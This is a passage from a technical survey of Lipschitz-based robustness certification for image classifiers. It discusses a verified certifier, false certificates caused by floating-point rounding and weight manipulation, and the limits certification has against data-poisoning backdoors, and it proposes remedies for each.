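Even correct power iteration can underestimate the norm, so Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, whose estimates approach the norm from above. The first step gives the fourth-root bound from the section on training, and each further step squares the matrix again and takes a higher root.

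Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose automated checker proves that code meets its specification. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and its correctness proof assumes some standard facts about norms. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74 per cent of predictions at radius 0.3, almost the same as the 95.76 per cent certified by GloRo's unverified code. Attacks left 97.46 per cent of predictions unchanged, so at most 1.72 per cent of all predictions were robust but uncertified. On CIFAR-10, the dense ReLU network was only 57.7 per cent accurate, and its certified accuracy was 36.0 per cent at radius 0.141. Tobler and colleagues suspect that dense ReLU networks lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on these photographs.

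### Rounding inside the network

Even a verified certifier can issue a false certificate if the network itself runs with rounded numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that such a network has no finite gain. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round to different values, so their outputs differ by a fixed amount.

For normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the errors are very small. Murray found false certificates from the verified program at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, but a search among ordinary 8-bit images at the usual radii found none. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of up to 0.009.

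An attacker who supplies the weights can use rounding errors to make certificates false. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel, apart from a small effect on which ReLU neurons are on. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so most of the detail in the neurons' values is lost before the subtraction. The network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found a differently classified image within that radius. Similar changes broke 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 per cent of the certificates there.

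Murray's remedy adds a rounding allowance to the usual test, so the margin must exceed the largest possible change in exact arithmetic plus a bound on how far rounding can move the scores for any input within the radius. This rejects all the false certificates that the searches had found. It lowers the certified share of predictions from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent on MNIST and from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. The drop is larger on CIFAR-10 because the possible rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 images are long vectors compared with the certified radius. Measuring the actual error with a more precise run of the network brings the CIFAR-10 figure back up to 33.0 per cent.

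The number of certificates lost to the allowance for rounding error depends mainly on the number format. In 64-bit arithmetic none are lost, and in 16-bit arithmetic all of them are. This matters for large networks, which often use low precision to save time. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt relies on reduced precision during training, so its gain limit depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. Murray's tests cover dense networks with at most twelve hidden layers. A computer has checked the proofs behind the method, but not the Python program that carries it out.

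### Certified and wrong

A prediction can be stable and wrong, and Murray's results indicate how often this happens. On HIGGS, a two-class dataset of simulated particle collisions, the certifier covers 82.9 per cent of the test predictions in exact arithmetic, but only 62.7 per cent are both certified and correct, so about a quarter of the certified predictions are wrong. The error rate among certified predictions is 22 per cent on CIFAR-10 and below 1 per cent on MNIST. Certified predictions are more reliable than average, since 42 per cent of all the CIFAR-10 network's predictions are wrong. But a user can't treat the certificate as evidence that the answer is right without knowing the error rate for that task.

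An attacker can cause such errors deliberately by poisoning the training data, for example by adding sevens with a small white square in one corner and labeling them as ones. A network that learns this rule may classify every marked seven as a one, with a margin large enough for a certificate. The certificate is valid because it describes the trained network, whether or not the training labels were correct.

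The gain bound does limit how faint the mark can be. If the network correctly classifies an unmarked image of a seven with a certified radius of 1.58, no mark with a Euclidean norm below 1.58 can change the prediction, even if the network is poisoned. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background has a norm of 3, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Limiting the effect of the training data requires a bound on how much individual examples can influence the weights. Brau and colleagues describe a step toward such a bound using differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide the contribution of any one example. A bound on the network's response to changes in its weights determines how much noise is needed.
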